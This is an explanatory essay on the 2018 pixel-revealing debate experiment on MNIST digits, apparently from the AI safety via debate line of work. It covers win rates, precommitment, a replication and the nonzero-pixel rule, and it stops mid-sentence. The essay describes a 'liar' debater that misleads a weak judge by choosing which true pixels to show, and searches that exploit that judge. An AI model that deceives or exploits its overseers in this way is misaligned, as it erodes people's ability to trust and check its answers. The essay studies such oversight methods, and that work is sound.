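# Pixel-Revealing Debate on Image Classifiers and What the Revealed Pixels Show

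## The pixel-revealing game and the question about its evidence

A pixel-revealing debate is a game between two computer players about an image. Both players see the whole image, while a third program, the judge, sees none of it at first. Each player claims that the image belongs to a different class. For example, one may claim that a handwritten digit is a 3 and the other that it is an 8. The players then take turns uncovering single pixels, and after a handful of pixels the judge picks one of the two claims. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* and ran the first experiment with it at the AI company OpenAI. The judge picked the true label in 88.9% of their six-pixel games, whereas on its own it named 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. This gain does not show whether the players uncovered the parts of the digit that make it a 3 and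 not an 8, or dots to which the judge, a weak classifier, happened to respond.

### Why a picture

Beyond reading digits, Irving and colleagues wanted a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. In their scheme, two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and both systems train to win. The scheme depends on it being "harder to lie than to refute a lie", a claim that Irving and colleagues treat as open to experiment.

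A direct test needed debaters more capable than their judge at some task, but in 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people and could not hold a free conversation. The experimenters therefore gave the debaters extra information, the image, in place of extra ability. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In the post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the full image represents information beyond human scale, and each revealed pixel represents one point in a discussion. The metaphor also has a practical basis. If a question came with a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky, or with the whole internet, debaters could show a person only excerpts, and a single pixel is the smallest possible excerpt.

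The worry behind the experiment is still current. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, fears that models will become compelling faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify. Labelled digits are convenient for studying the difference between being compelling and being accurate, because the experimenter knows the right answer and can inspect all the evidence the judge received.

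### The digits and the judge

MNIST is a public collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training classifiers and 10,000 for testing them. Census employees and high-school students in the United States wrote the digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, and each pixel holds one grey value. The strokes are light on a black background, which is recorded as zero. MNIST's makers scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then centred it in the grid by its centre of mass.

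A classifier turns those 784 numbers into ten scores, one for each digit. The usual kind for images is a convolutional network, which passes small learned filters over the picture, passes further filters over the results, and combines what comes out into one raw score per class. This raw score is the logit. Writing S_c for the logit of class c, a standard formula called the softmax turns the ten logits into probabilities that add up to one:

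P_c = exp(S_c) / (exp(S_0) + exp(S_1) + … + exp(S_9))

Training the network means showing it labelled images and adjusting its filters and weights, step by step, to raise the probability of the correct label.

The judge in the 2018 game is a classifier of this kind that receives much less information. One input grid marks which pixels are revealed, and the other holds their brightness, with zeros everywhere else. Irving and colleagues trained one sparse judge on six pixels per image and another on four, drawing the pixels at random from the inked part of each digit. They then froze each judge, because training it together with the players would have used the true labels during play, and debate is meant to work without them.

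### One game in order

The experimenters show both players an image from the MNIST test set. The honest player defends the true class, and the liar defends a false one. Both declare their labels before any pixel is revealed. This precommitment stops the liar from switching to whichever wrong digit the first few pixels resemble, although the liar may pick the most promising of the nine false digits at the start.

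The players then take turns revealing pixels. In the six-pixel game, each player reveals three and may choose only pixels with ink in them. The judge sees only the revealed pixels, less than 1% of the grid, and whichever player's class has the higher logit, the honest player's or the liar's, wins. The judge ignores the other eight logits, so a player can win with a class that isn't the judge's top choice. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the judge gives a logit of 4.0 to the digit 9, 2.5 to the digit 8 and 1.0 to the digit 3. Choosing among all ten digits, the judge would answer 9, but in a debate between 8 and 3, the player arguing for 8 wins.

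Before each move, a player runs a search of 10,000 trial continuations, feeds the finished masks to the judge, and picks the move the search favours most. The players have no instructions about loops or strokes, and they value a pixel only for helping to move the judge's comparison in their favour.

Players cannot fake pixels, which the paper treats as a condition for debate to work at all, since nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody can see the coin. But a player can still mislead by choosing which true pixels to reveal. If the image is an 8 and the liar calls it a 3, the liar can reveal ink only from the right-hand curves, which look much alike in both digits. The honest player then has to reveal ink from the left side of the loops, where a 3 has none. If the image is a 3 and the liar calls it an 8, the telling part is an empty patch, and the rule about ink prevents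 either player from revealing it.

### Measuring what matters to a classifier

Researchers could estimate which parts of an image a classifier depends on well before this game existed. A saliency map scores each pixel by how strongly it affects the classifier's output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) start with a classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image it behaves roughly like one, with weights equal to the derivatives of the logit S_c with respect to the pixels. The map is therefore |∂S_c/∂x| for each pixel x, and one backward pass through the network computes all of it. A high value means that a small change in the pixel's brightness would shift the logit a lot. The map doesn't show the direction of the shift,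 because the formula keeps only the size of the derivative. It also describes small changes to a complete image, which are very different from removing 778 of its 784 pixels.

Occlusion analysis is cruder and easier to picture. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. With the square over a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the network's best guess became the tennis ball that was also in the picture. For a region R and a class c,

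importance of R = S_c(image with R visible) − S_c(image with R hidden)

A positive value means the region counted as evidence for the class. A negative value means the score rose when the region was removed, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) interprets as a possible sign of another, confusing class at that spot. The size of the square determines how fine the map is. *Convolutional neural network based decoders for surface codes* (2023) calculates that a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, moved four pixels at a time over an image of MNIST's size, gives a map of 7 by 7 values.

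On digits, the colour painted over the region also matters. A grey square on the black background of an MNIST image can itself look like a 0, or like part of an 8 or a 9, according to *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022). Black paint avoids this, but it doesn't change background that is already black, so empty areas get an importance of exactly zero even where their emptiness rules out another digit.

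Both methods also deal with one class at a time, whereas the judge in a debate always chooses between two. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, show why this makes a difference with a photograph of a crested auklet, a seabird. An ordinary importance map might mark the bird's crown, slender neck and coloured beak. Ask why the bird is not a red-faced cormorant, and much of that list drops out, because the cormorant shares it. The beak remains. Their method takes a second image that the network assigns to the rival class and looks for the smallest number of regions to transplant from it before the network changes its answer. It works greedily, trying every pairing of a cell in one image with a cell in the other, keeping the swap that most raises the rival's probability, and repeating until the label flips. (The cells belong to the network's internal feature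 grid and not to the raw picture. Free changes to the pixels would probably give nothing a person could interpret.)

Here, a region of an image is class-defining relative to a rival class if changing it would make people, or an accurate classifier that sees the whole image, assign the image to that rival. The region can be blank or contain ink. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) give an MNIST example in which a 3 would become a 5 if a short horizontal line appeared at the top. They borrow the idea from medicine, where the absence of sputum and chills means that a patient with cough, cold and fever probably has flu rather than pneumonia.

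### Three readings of a winning pixel

When a pixel helps a player win, one reading is that it lies in a class-defining region and influenced the judge by showing a feature that separates the two digits. OpenAI's illustration, in which the liar calls a 5 a 6, suggests this reading. If so, redrawing the strokes around the pixel on the complete image should make people and accurate classifiers change their answer to the rival digit. The honest player's choices should also depend on the lie. If the image is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 3, the honest player should reveal pixels in the upright stroke at the upper left, which a 3 lacks. If the liar claims it is a 6, that stroke is much less useful, and the honest player should choose pixels elsewhere.

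The pixel may instead be a real statistical clue that means nothing to a person. MNIST centres every digit by its mass, so the position of a single inked pixel could well make one class more likely than another, and a classifier can learn this. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines such clues precisely for problems with two classes. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any number computed from the image x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it correlates with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the worst small change it can to each image. A useful feature that is not robust still predicts the label, and ordinary training will pick it up because training rewards prediction, whether or not people can make sense of the pattern.

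Their evidence came from images that the experimenters had altered slightly. Debate uses unaltered images, so *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) is the closer precedent. Carter and colleagues looked for small sets of unaltered pixels that suffice for a confident answer when all the others are masked. They also devised a test that carries over to debate, which is to train a new classifier from scratch on only the selected pixels and then try it on the selected pixels of new images. If the classifier does well, the pixels carry information about the class. If people cannot name the class from the same pixels, that information is not of a kind they use.

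The honest player knows the true label, so a new classifier trained on the pixels it reveals could learn to infer the label from their placement alone. Carter and colleagues guarded against a version of this problem by selecting pixels for the class that the network predicted, whether or not it was correct. Most people would struggle to identify a digit from any six pixels, so their failure to do so shows little unless it is compared with how they do on random pixels from the same digits.

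The least welcome reading is judge exploitation, in which the pixel sways this particular judge without supporting the claimed class. A digit with 100 inked pixels offers about 1.2 billion different sets of six, while the six-pixel judge trained on fewer than four million masks across all digits. The players therefore search among combinations that were almost all absent from the judge's training, and keep those with the most favourable scores, including scores that are wrong. OpenAI acknowledged the general risk, writing that debate does not attempt to address adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a classifier. If the judge is being exploited, winning pixels should lose their effect on a second judge that differs only in its random starting weights, or on one trained on the players' own masks. More search should also bring more wins for false claims.

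Poor transfer between judges does not by itself show whether the revealed pixels carry valid evidence. Carter and colleagues found that pixels that led one network to a confident classification often failed to do so with another, even when the two had the same design. They attributed this to the many different valid patterns that a network might learn. A test with a second judge therefore has to be combined with the test that trains a new classifier on the pixels.

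The readings are compatible. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes predictive patterns that are accidents of a dataset from patterns that look meaningless by themselves but are connected to meaningful ones. A pixel on the edge of a distinctive stroke could easily be the second kind. Knowing who won the game doesn't show how to read the pixels, because the honest player runs the same search against the same judge as the liar and will take a pixel that exploits the judge whenever that pixel scores best.

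## What the win rates show

For the judge in the 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues took a small convolutional network from a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's software library for neural networks, and changed only its input, from one grid to two. One grid holds the mask, which marks the revealed pixels, and the other holds their brightness. Hidden pixels and revealed black pixels both have a brightness of zero, so a network needs the mask to distinguish them. In this game, however, the nonzero-pixel rule keeps black pixels hidden, so the brightness grid alone would show where every revealed pixel lies.

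The six-pixel judge trained on 30,000 batches of 128 masked digits, or 64 random masks per training image. The four-pixel judge trained on 50,000 batches. Both used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. On test digits with random masks, the six-pixel judge classified 59.4% correctly and the four-pixel judge 48.2%.

### How the players choose pixels

The players need no training. They pick pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs made famous. Each trial continuation is called a rollout. The search records how well each pixel has done so far and sends later rollouts mostly towards the successful ones. To keep it from settling too early, a bonus favours pixels that it has rarely tried:

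bonus for pixel a = P × √(rollouts so far from this position) / (1 + rollouts so far through a)

P is one divided by the number of inked pixels, so every pixel starts with the same bonus. After 10,000 rollouts, the player reveals the pixel that the search visited most.

A search of 10,000 samples can cover every possible continuation only near the end of a game. In a digit with 100 inked pixels, there are 96 × 95 = 9,120 continuations when two reveals are left in the game, so a player could in principle try them all. With three reveals left, there are 884,640. At the opening move, the search samples less than one in 100,000 of the possible six-pixel masks.

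The players run this search on the test images, with unlimited access to the judge. Irving and colleagues describe this as modelling debaters with no generalisation error. The judge, however, must generalise from the random masks it was trained on to masks chosen by two opponents.

### Nine games for each image

To let the liar choose any false digit under precommitment, the experimenters played nine games on each image, one for each false digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if it won any of them.

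Under this rule, one unlucky search can make the honest player lose an image it should have won. If it should win all nine games but loses each one 5% of the time because of an unlucky search, it would win all nine on only 0.95⁹ = 63% of images. To reduce this effect, Irving and colleagues played three games per lie with different random seeds and averaged the results. Without this step, the honest player's score falls from 88.9% to 87.7% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 83.8% with four. Because the seeds vary only the search, they don't show how much the scores would change with a judge trained from different starting weights.

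In the accompanying post, Irving and colleagues write that the liar wins 11.1% of games. That figure is for a liar who always has the best of nine lies. A liar defending a randomly assigned false digit would win between 1.2% of games (if only one lie worked on each image the honest player lost) and 11.1% (if all nine did). The rate must also vary a lot by digit, because most successful lies claim an 8 or a 9.

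The experimenters also ran a version without precommitment. In this version, the players play one game per image, the judge's answer is whichever of the ten digits has the highest logit, and any wrong answer counts as a win for the liar. The liar can start by making a 4 look like a 9 and switch to 7 if the honest player's pixels rule out the 9.

| Pixels | First to move | Judge on random pixels | Honest wins, no precommitment | Honest wins, precommitment |
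|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is less than one percentage point either way. The differences in the table are much larger.

### Why it pays to move second

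The honest player does better whenever the liar moves first. Irving and colleagues explain this with a strategy-stealing argument. If a player can force a win by moving first, the same player can also force a win by moving second, by always ignoring the opponent's latest pixel and playing as if it had not yet appeared. If the strategy calls for a pixel that the opponent has just revealed, the player can reveal any other pixel and treat it as the opponent's move. At the end, the judge sees the same set of pixels that the original strategy would have produced. This works because the judge sees only the set of pixels, not who revealed each one or when.

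Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, reach the same conclusion in a mathematical model of debate inspired by the digit game. They use a general inequality:

max over x of (min over y of φ(x, y)) ≤ min over y of (max over x of φ(x, y))

Here φ is the judge's final belief. One player picks x to raise it, and the other picks y to lower it. On the left, the player who wants a high value chooses before seeing y. On the right, that player chooses after seeing y and can't do worse. The two sides can be equal, so moving second may not help much.

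Moving last helps the liar by about three points with precommitment. Without it, the advantage is 14.1 points with six pixels and 17.4 with four. A liar who moves last and hasn't committed to a digit can look at all the pixels revealed so far, then choose both a pixel and the digit that pixel favours. Precommitment removes most of the advantage by taking away the choice of digit.

### How far 59.4% and 88.9% compare

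The headline comparison is between a classifier that chooses among ten digits and a contest between two. On a single fixed mask, the two tests are equivalent if the honest player must beat all nine lies. The honest player beats a given lie if the true digit has a higher logit than the false one, so it beats all nine exactly when the true digit has the highest logit, which is also when the judge would have named the digit correctly. The chance level for the nine-lie score is therefore 10%, as it is for a ten-way guess, rather than the 50% of a single two-way contest.

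Precommitment breaks the equivalence, because the mask no longer has to stay fixed. Write S_true(m) for the true digit's logit on mask m, and S_lie(m) for a false digit's. The honest player has to achieve:

without precommitment: S_true(m) > S_lie(m) for all nine lies, on one mask m

with precommitment: S_true(m) > S_lie(m) for each lie, on a mask m that may differ from lie to lie

If the image is a 5, the honest player without precommitment has three pixels to rule out all nine other digits. With precommitment, it can use all three to rule out the 6, then choose three different pixels when the lie is a 3. Across the nine games it can choose up to 27 different pixels, although the judge never sees more than six at once.

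Separate masks help the honest player because the pixels in each one are chosen to answer a particular lie. If the pixels were random, playing nine games on nine different masks would probably lower the honest player's score, since each new mask is another chance to lose.

The 59.4% for random pixels should therefore be compared with 74.4%, the result without precommitment. In both cases the judge sees six pixels from one mask and chooses among ten digits, so the only difference is who picks the pixels. Letting the players pick adds 15.0 percentage points, even though half of the pixels come from a player trying to mislead the judge. Precommitment adds another 14.5. With four pixels, letting the players pick adds 11.5 points and precommitment adds 25.5. An honest player who has to move first in the four-pixel game without precommitment does barely better than random pixels, at 51.0% against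 48.2%.

Irving and colleagues suggest in their post that debate helps because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than pixels that convincingly demonstrate a lie. The 15-point gain is consistent with that explanation. It could also arise if the judge leans towards the true digit on most masks, for whatever reason, and two equally strong searches cancel some of the noise without removing that lean.

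The 88.9% figure also depends on someone knowing the true digit in order to appoint an honest player, and nobody knows it for an unlabelled image. But the result carries over to unlabelled images if one runs a debate between each of the 45 pairs of digits and accepts the digit that wins all its debates. When the honest player moves first, it beats every lie on 87.4% of images, and by the strategy-stealing argument it should also win those debates when moving second. On these images the true digit wins all its debates, and every other digit loses at least the one against the true digit. Apart from noise in the search, the procedure would then be right at least 87.4% of the time without using a label during play. It would also show the judge 270 pixels in groups of six, which is more than all the ink in a digit with 100 inked pixels, so even a weak judge should do better than it does with a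 single debate.

### The replication at the AI Safety Camp

In 2019, Vojtěch Kovařík, Anna Gajdova, David Lindner, Lukas Finnveden and Rajashree Agrawal rebuilt the experiment at the third AI Safety Camp. They used a more standard form of tree search, published their code, and got win rates close to those from 2018. They also varied the length of the game (4, 6 or 10 pixels) and the strength of the players, from random moves up to 100,000 rollouts per move. The honest player won more often in games with more pixels.

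Heavy search takes a lot of computation, so the group tested stronger players on fewer images: 10,000 for random play, 4,000 for 100 rollouts, 400 for 1,000 rollouts, and 100 for each of the two strongest settings. With 100 images, a true win rate of 85% could easily produce a measured rate anywhere between 78% and 92%. The replication therefore confirms that the effect exists and is large, but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

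The small samples matter most at the top of the range, where the honest player's win rate dropped between 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts. The group suggested that the sample size might explain the drop, which is entirely plausible with 100 images. Judge exploitation could also cause such a drop, and the results can't show which explanation is correct.

They also found that the advantage of moving second was very large for weak players and mostly disappeared for strong ones. They conjectured that the player who moves last has an easier search because fewer moves remain. The counts given earlier support this, since the player choosing the final pixel of a six-pixel game has only 95 options to compare. In the 2018 results, though, there is still a gap of 14 points at 10,000 rollouts when the liar makes no commitment. A gap like that between two win rates from separate samples of 100 images would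 have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the replication may have been too small to detect the remaining advantage.

The group then moved the game to Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, in the same format as the digits. The honest player won somewhat less often. The group attributed this mostly to the larger number of non-black pixels, which they estimated gives each move about ten times as many options, so the same search covers less of the game. Search can't be the whole explanation, because clothing is still harder in a later redesign, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, which divides each picture into 36 cells, reveals four of them and computes perfect play exactly. In its four-turn debates, the first agent commits to the true class on 95.3% of digits and 79.6% of clothing pictures. Even a classifier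 that sees the whole picture reaches only 90.5% on clothing, compared with 99.2% on digits.

### A classifier trained on debate outcomes

The camp also used the game as its inventors intended, as a source of training signal, and Kovařík and Carey cite the work for this. The group trained a classifier that could see whole digits, without giving it any true labels. For each image, the classifier proposed a digit, and a player defended that digit before the six-pixel judge against a liar with no precommitment. The group updated the classifier's weights towards the proposed digit only if the defender won. Training was stable, and the trained classifier was right significantly more often than the honest player had won the debates.

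A classifier can be more accurate than the verdicts it is trained on. According to the group, this is because some of the errors cancel out during training. Suppose that for a certain style of 4, the claim "4" wins 70% of its debates and the claim "9" wins 30%. Training pushes the classifier towards "4" more often than towards "9", so it can end up answering "4" every time. For this to work, the truth must win more often than any single rival claim across many similar images. Where a lie wins consistently, say for every 4 with a nearly closed top, the classifier would learn the lie.

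Most of the improvement probably came from pooling many noisy verdicts rather than from skilled selection of pixels. To save computing time, the players used only 100 rollouts per move, and the group acknowledged that debates this weak give about the same training performance as debates with random moves. The judge had also already been trained on labelled digits, so the process still relied on labels indirectly.

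The group also warned that averaging the honest player's results over moving first and moving second does not accurately measure whether the true answer is the best one to defend. That is what matters in a real use of debate, because the players would choose their answers. A true digit that loses to one lie may still be the best choice if that lie loses to several other digits. And even if an answer wins 99.9% of its debates against random opponents, one false answer might still do better. Counting an image only when the truth beats all nine lies, as the 2018 experiment did, avoids the second problem but is too strict in the first case. The group planned to measure directly whether the true answer is the best choice, which takes much more computation.

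### What a win rate leaves out

Each game ends in a comparison of two logits, and the score records only which is larger. Wins that rest on a revealing part of the digit, wins that exploit the judge, and narrow wins that a slightly different judge would have reversed all count equally toward the 88.9%.

The 2018 experiment also compared debate only with random pixels. It had no version in which a single player picks all the pixels to support one digit, so the table cannot show how much the opponent contributes. Nor did it average the judge's answers over many random masks of the same image, which would show how accurate the judge can be when nobody chooses the pixels. Both comparisons matter a great deal in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, which uses a game with cells in place of pixels. There, the judge is right on 60.6% of digits from one random mask, 93.5%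 when its answers are averaged over all possible masks, 90.4% with a lone advocate, and 95.3% with debate. These figures do not transfer directly to the 2018 game, but because averaging over masks comes within two points of debate without selecting any evidence, high accuracy alone is not enough to conclude that the players found the informative parts of the digit.

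## What the revealed pixels and the errors look like

Besides the win rates, OpenAI published some of the games and two charts of the judge's errors. Irving and colleagues explain only one of the games in words. The image is a 5, and the liar calls it a 6. The liar moves first and reveals ink along the curve at the bottom. The honest player answers with ink in the top right corner, where, according to their post, most 6s in MNIST have none. After three pixels each, the judge picks the 5.

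A small drawing makes it easier to see what each side is doing. Here each digit has 15 cells, with # for ink and a dot for black:

```
    5          6          8          4          9
  # # #      # . .      # # #      # . #      # # #
  # . .      # . .      # . #      # . #      # . #
  # # #      # # #      # # #      # # #      # # #
  . . #      # . #      # . #      . . #      . . #
  # # #      # # #      # # #      . . #      # # #
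```

The 5 has 11 inked cells, and the 6 shares nine of them, including the whole bottom row. The two it doesn't share are the middle and right cells of the top row. The 6 has one inked cell that the 5 lacks, on the left of the fourth row, where its loop closes.

### The honest player's pixels

A judge that knows both shapes can rule out the 6 as soon as it sees either of those two top cells. Erasing both leaves a figure one cell away from the 6 and two away from the 5, so the top bar is a class-defining region in this drawing. The honest player's choice fits that reading well, but it also responds to the false claim of a 6. The upright stroke at the upper left would refute a 3, but it can't refute a 6 because it appears in both the 5 and the 6.

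The choice also fits the statistical reading, since the lack of ink at a given spot in most 6s is a fact about frequencies in MNIST. Irving and colleagues did not redraw the digit to see whether people's answers would change. The telling pixel may also be luck. Three cells drawn at random from the 5 include at least one cell of the top bar 49% of the time, so one game with a telling pixel is weak evidence that the search favors such pixels. The game also served to explain the rules, so Irving and colleagues had good reason to pick one that is easy to follow.

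### The liar's pixels

The liar's choice is harder to classify. Both digits have the bottom curve, so a person who knew that a liar had picked those pixels should learn nothing from them. The judge, however, learned from masks drawn at random. An ideal judge of random masks would weigh each class by how often a random draw from its images produces exactly the revealed pixels:

weight of class c = average over images x in class c of: 1 / C(N_x, 6) if x has ink at all six revealed pixels, and 0 if it does not

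N_x is the number of inked pixels in image x, and C(N_x, 6) is the number of ways to pick six of them. (This version ignores brightness.)

Suppose the two digits share all six revealed cells. A random draw of six from the 6's ten inked cells produces that exact set one time in 210, and a draw from the 5's 11 cells produces it one time in 462. The ideal judge therefore favours the 6 by 2.2 to 1. This reasoning is sound for random draws, because 82% of draws from the 5 would include some of the top bar. It fails here because the liar avoided the bar on purpose.

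Pixels like these should mislead any judge trained on random masks, whatever its starting weights, so they would pass a transfer test between two such judges. They should lose their effect on a judge trained on the players' own masks. They are real evidence when pixels are chosen at random but not when an opponent chooses them, so they fall somewhere between the statistical reading and judge exploitation. In the published game they weren't enough, because a single pixel from the top bar outweighs them.

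### Twenty-four sample games

Irving and colleagues also print 24 six-pixel games with precommitment, six for each combination of who moves first and who wins. The liar therefore wins half of them, compared with 11.1% over the whole test set. In the interactive panel in their post, the liar also wins half the games, because they considered the liar's wins more interesting.

| First to move | Honest player wins | Liar wins |
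|---|---|---|
| Honest player | 0 as 1, 7 as 8, 4 as 5, 1 as 2, 9 as 0, 3 as 4 | 9 as 3, 4 as 8, 3 as 8, 4 as 9, 2 as 3, 1 as 2 |
| Liar | 5 as 6, 0 as 1, 8 as 9, 9 as 0, 5 as 6, 8 as 9 | 5 as 9, 5 as 3, 9 as 8, 2 as 3, 4 as 8, 7 as 2 |

Each entry gives the true digit and then the lie. The liar used an 8 or a 9 in six of its 12 wins, compared with three of its 12 losses.

The game in which the judge mistook a 5 for a 3 is hard to explain under the class-defining reading. The honest player moved last, and the upright stroke at the upper left should have identified the digit as a 5. Either the honest player didn't reveal that stroke, the judge didn't respond to it as a person would, or this 5 was so badly written that the stroke was not where it should be.

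The pictures mark the position and order of every move. They can illustrate all three readings, but they can't show how common any of them is. That would require a count, over the 10,000 test images, of where the honest player's pixels, the liar's pixels and random pixels fall, and that count is missing.

### Where the errors fall

A confusion matrix is a table showing how often a classifier mistook each digit for each of the others. Irving and colleagues print two of them for the six-pixel judge, leaving out the correct answers. The errors show no obvious pattern when the pixels are random, but with debate the successful lies are concentrated on 8 and 9. A 5 is particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

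The two matrices are harder to compare because they count different events. On each random mask, the judge picks one of ten digits, so it can make at most one error. In debate, the liar tries all nine false digits and runs a new search for each. Whatever its cause, a slight bias towards 8 that is too small to stand out among some 4,000 random errors spread over 90 possible confusions could become a strong pattern when the liar searches for masks that bring it out.

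Irving and colleagues suspect that the nonzero-pixel rule causes this pattern. The honest player could prove that a digit is not an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rule forbids this because black pixels have a value of zero. Their paper calls the pattern "likely an artifact" of the rule, while the post says only that it may be one.

### Ink that fits inside other ink

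In the drawing, the 8 has ink in all 11 of the 5's inked cells and in two more, on the right of the second row and on the left of the fourth, which are black in the 5. An honest player defending the 5 therefore has no inked cell to reveal that an 8 lacks. The 4 has the same problem with the 9, which has ink in all nine of the 4's inked cells and in three more.

If the image is instead an 8 and the liar calls it a 5, the honest player can refute the lie at once by revealing either of the 8's two extra cells. The rule should therefore help only lies that name a digit with ink in more places than the true digit.

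If the other digits are drawn in the same style, like those on a pocket calculator, the 8 has every segment lit and contains all nine others. The 9 contains five (1, 3, 4, 5 and 7), and no other digit contains more than two. Many people write a 9 with a straight tail and no stroke at the bottom. Such a 9 no longer contains a 3 or a 5, but it still contains three digits and stays in second place. The two digits that contain the most others are therefore the same two that stand out in the confusion matrix, which is good support for the explanation Irving and colleagues propose.

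The sample games are consistent with this. In six of the liar's 12 wins, the true digit fits inside the false one. The same is true of only one of the honest player's 12 wins, where the liar called a 7 an 8. But in the liar's other six wins, such as the 7 passed off as a 2 or the 9 passed off as a 3, the true digit has ink that the false one lacks, and the rule let the honest player show it. Those wins need another explanation, which might be odd handwriting in some cases and exploitation of the judge in others.

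### How much the rule costs the honest player

Under this rule, the liar doesn't win every game in which one digit fits inside another. The 5 in the drawing has 11 cells, so a random draw of six produces any particular set once in 462 tries. The 8 has 13 cells, so a draw from it produces the same set only once in 1,716. If the six revealed cells all belong to the 5, the ideal judge of random masks would therefore still favour the 5, by 3.7 to 1.

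Variation in handwriting can reverse that margin. Real 5s differ in slant and in the size of the bowl, so a given 5 may have ink at only some of the six pixels. If 20% of 5s have ink at all six and every 8 does, the weights become 0.2/462 for the 5 and 1/1,716 for the 8, and the 8 wins. A liar can search an unusual 5 for such pixels. The judge would then be answering as it was trained to, because six random pixels in those positions would come from an 8 more often than from a 5.

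If the honest player could reveal a black pixel, it would not have to compete over margins like this. In the drawing, either gap in the 5 rules out the 8 completely, just as the top bar rules out the 6.

Judge exploitation could produce the same confusion matrix. Classifiers often favour one or two classes when an input looks unlike their training data, as a mask picked by two opposed searches does. If this judge fell back on 8 and 9, liars would win by claiming those digits even without any resemblance to the true digit. Repeating the experiment with several judges trained from different starting weights would help distinguish the explanations. The fallback classes should sometimes change between judges, but a 5 fits inside an 8 for all of them. The published matrix for debate comes from a single judge.

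### Features that define a class by their absence

The missing strokes in these examples are what Dhurandhar and colleagues, writing outside the debate literature, call pertinent negatives, which are factors whose absence is necessary for a classification. They hold that a complete explanation also needs pertinent positives, the factors whose presence is minimally sufficient to justify the classification.

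The top bar of the 5 can serve as a pertinent positive when the rival is a 6. When the rival is an 8, none of the 5's inked cells can serve as one, and its pertinent negatives are the two gaps. The nonzero-pixel rule therefore limits the players to pertinent positives, which are half of what Dhurandhar and colleagues count as an explanation and, for some pairs of digits, the less useful half.

*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that changes the classifier's answer. Filling both gaps in the 5 is such a change, so the gaps are class-defining regions relative to the 8. But the players in the 2018 game cannot reveal pixels in blank regions, however strong they are, so a map of the revealed pixels will leave those regions empty even where they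 matter most.

MNIST digits have 150 nonzero pixels on average, according to *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition* (2013), so the rule against revealing black pixels puts about 634 of the 784 pixels off limits. Many of these lie in the margin, which is black for every digit, so revealing them would prove nothing. A much smaller number would help distinguish a digit from the digits it most resembles.

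### Playing with black pixels

Lifting the rule would require letting the players choose from the whole grid and retraining the judge on masks that include black pixels. The 2018 judge trained only on inked pixels, so although its mask could mark a black pixel as revealed, its response to one would be unpredictable. If the experimenters drew the new training masks uniformly from the whole grid, six pixels would include about one inked pixel on average, and 28% of masks would include none. The judge's unaided accuracy would probably fall far below 59.4%, which may be one reason for the rule.

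The AI Safety Camp replication kept the rule. The 36-cell game in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* drops it, so players may reveal any cell, including blank ones. However, the game also sets every hidden cell to zero. *my personal research agenda version 1*, which describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same game, says this colours the hidden regions black. A judge that receives only the resulting picture can't tell a revealed blank cell from a hidden one.

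The judge can still learn something about blank areas. It always sees four cells, so if only three contain ink, the fourth must be blank, but the picture doesn't show where it is. When a stroke ends partway across a revealed cell, the black remainder of that cell must be real background. The trained judges in the four-turn debates get slightly more information because each revealed cell arrives in a separate input channel. An empty channel shows at which turn a player chose a blank cell, but not where the cell is. An honest player defending a 5 against an 8 can therefore point to a gap only if some ink shares the cell with it.

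The 95.3% that debate reaches on digits in this game therefore does not test what Irving and colleagues suspected. It is also an average over all digits, so it does not show whether 8 and 9 are still the most successful lies. No published experiment seems to have combined a judge that recognises revealed black pixels with a count of successful lies by digit. If the rule caused the pattern, false claims of 8 and 9 should succeed in such an experiment about as rarely as other lies. Passing off an 8 as a 5 might become slightly easier, because a liar could point to the gap in any loop the writer left open.

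## What theory says optimal players will reveal

The win rates and sample games come from players with limited search. A mathematical model can assume perfect players instead and ask which pixels they would choose. Write D(m) for the judge's logit for the true digit minus its logit for the lie when it sees mask m. The honest player wants D to end above zero, and the liar wants it below. If the honest player moves first in the six-pixel game, perfect play leads to the value

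V = max over p₁ of min over p₂ of max over p₃ of min over p₄ of max over p₅ of min over p₆ of D({p₁, …, p₆})

where each p is a pixel that neither player has revealed yet. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The liar knows the first five pixels and picks the p₆ that makes D smallest. The honest player picks p₅ expecting this, and so on back to the opening move. The honest player wins if V is above zero.

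The image enters this formula only through D. Players earn their reward by moving this particular judge, so their pixels are class-defining only as far as the judge's scores track the truth. D can be split into two parts:

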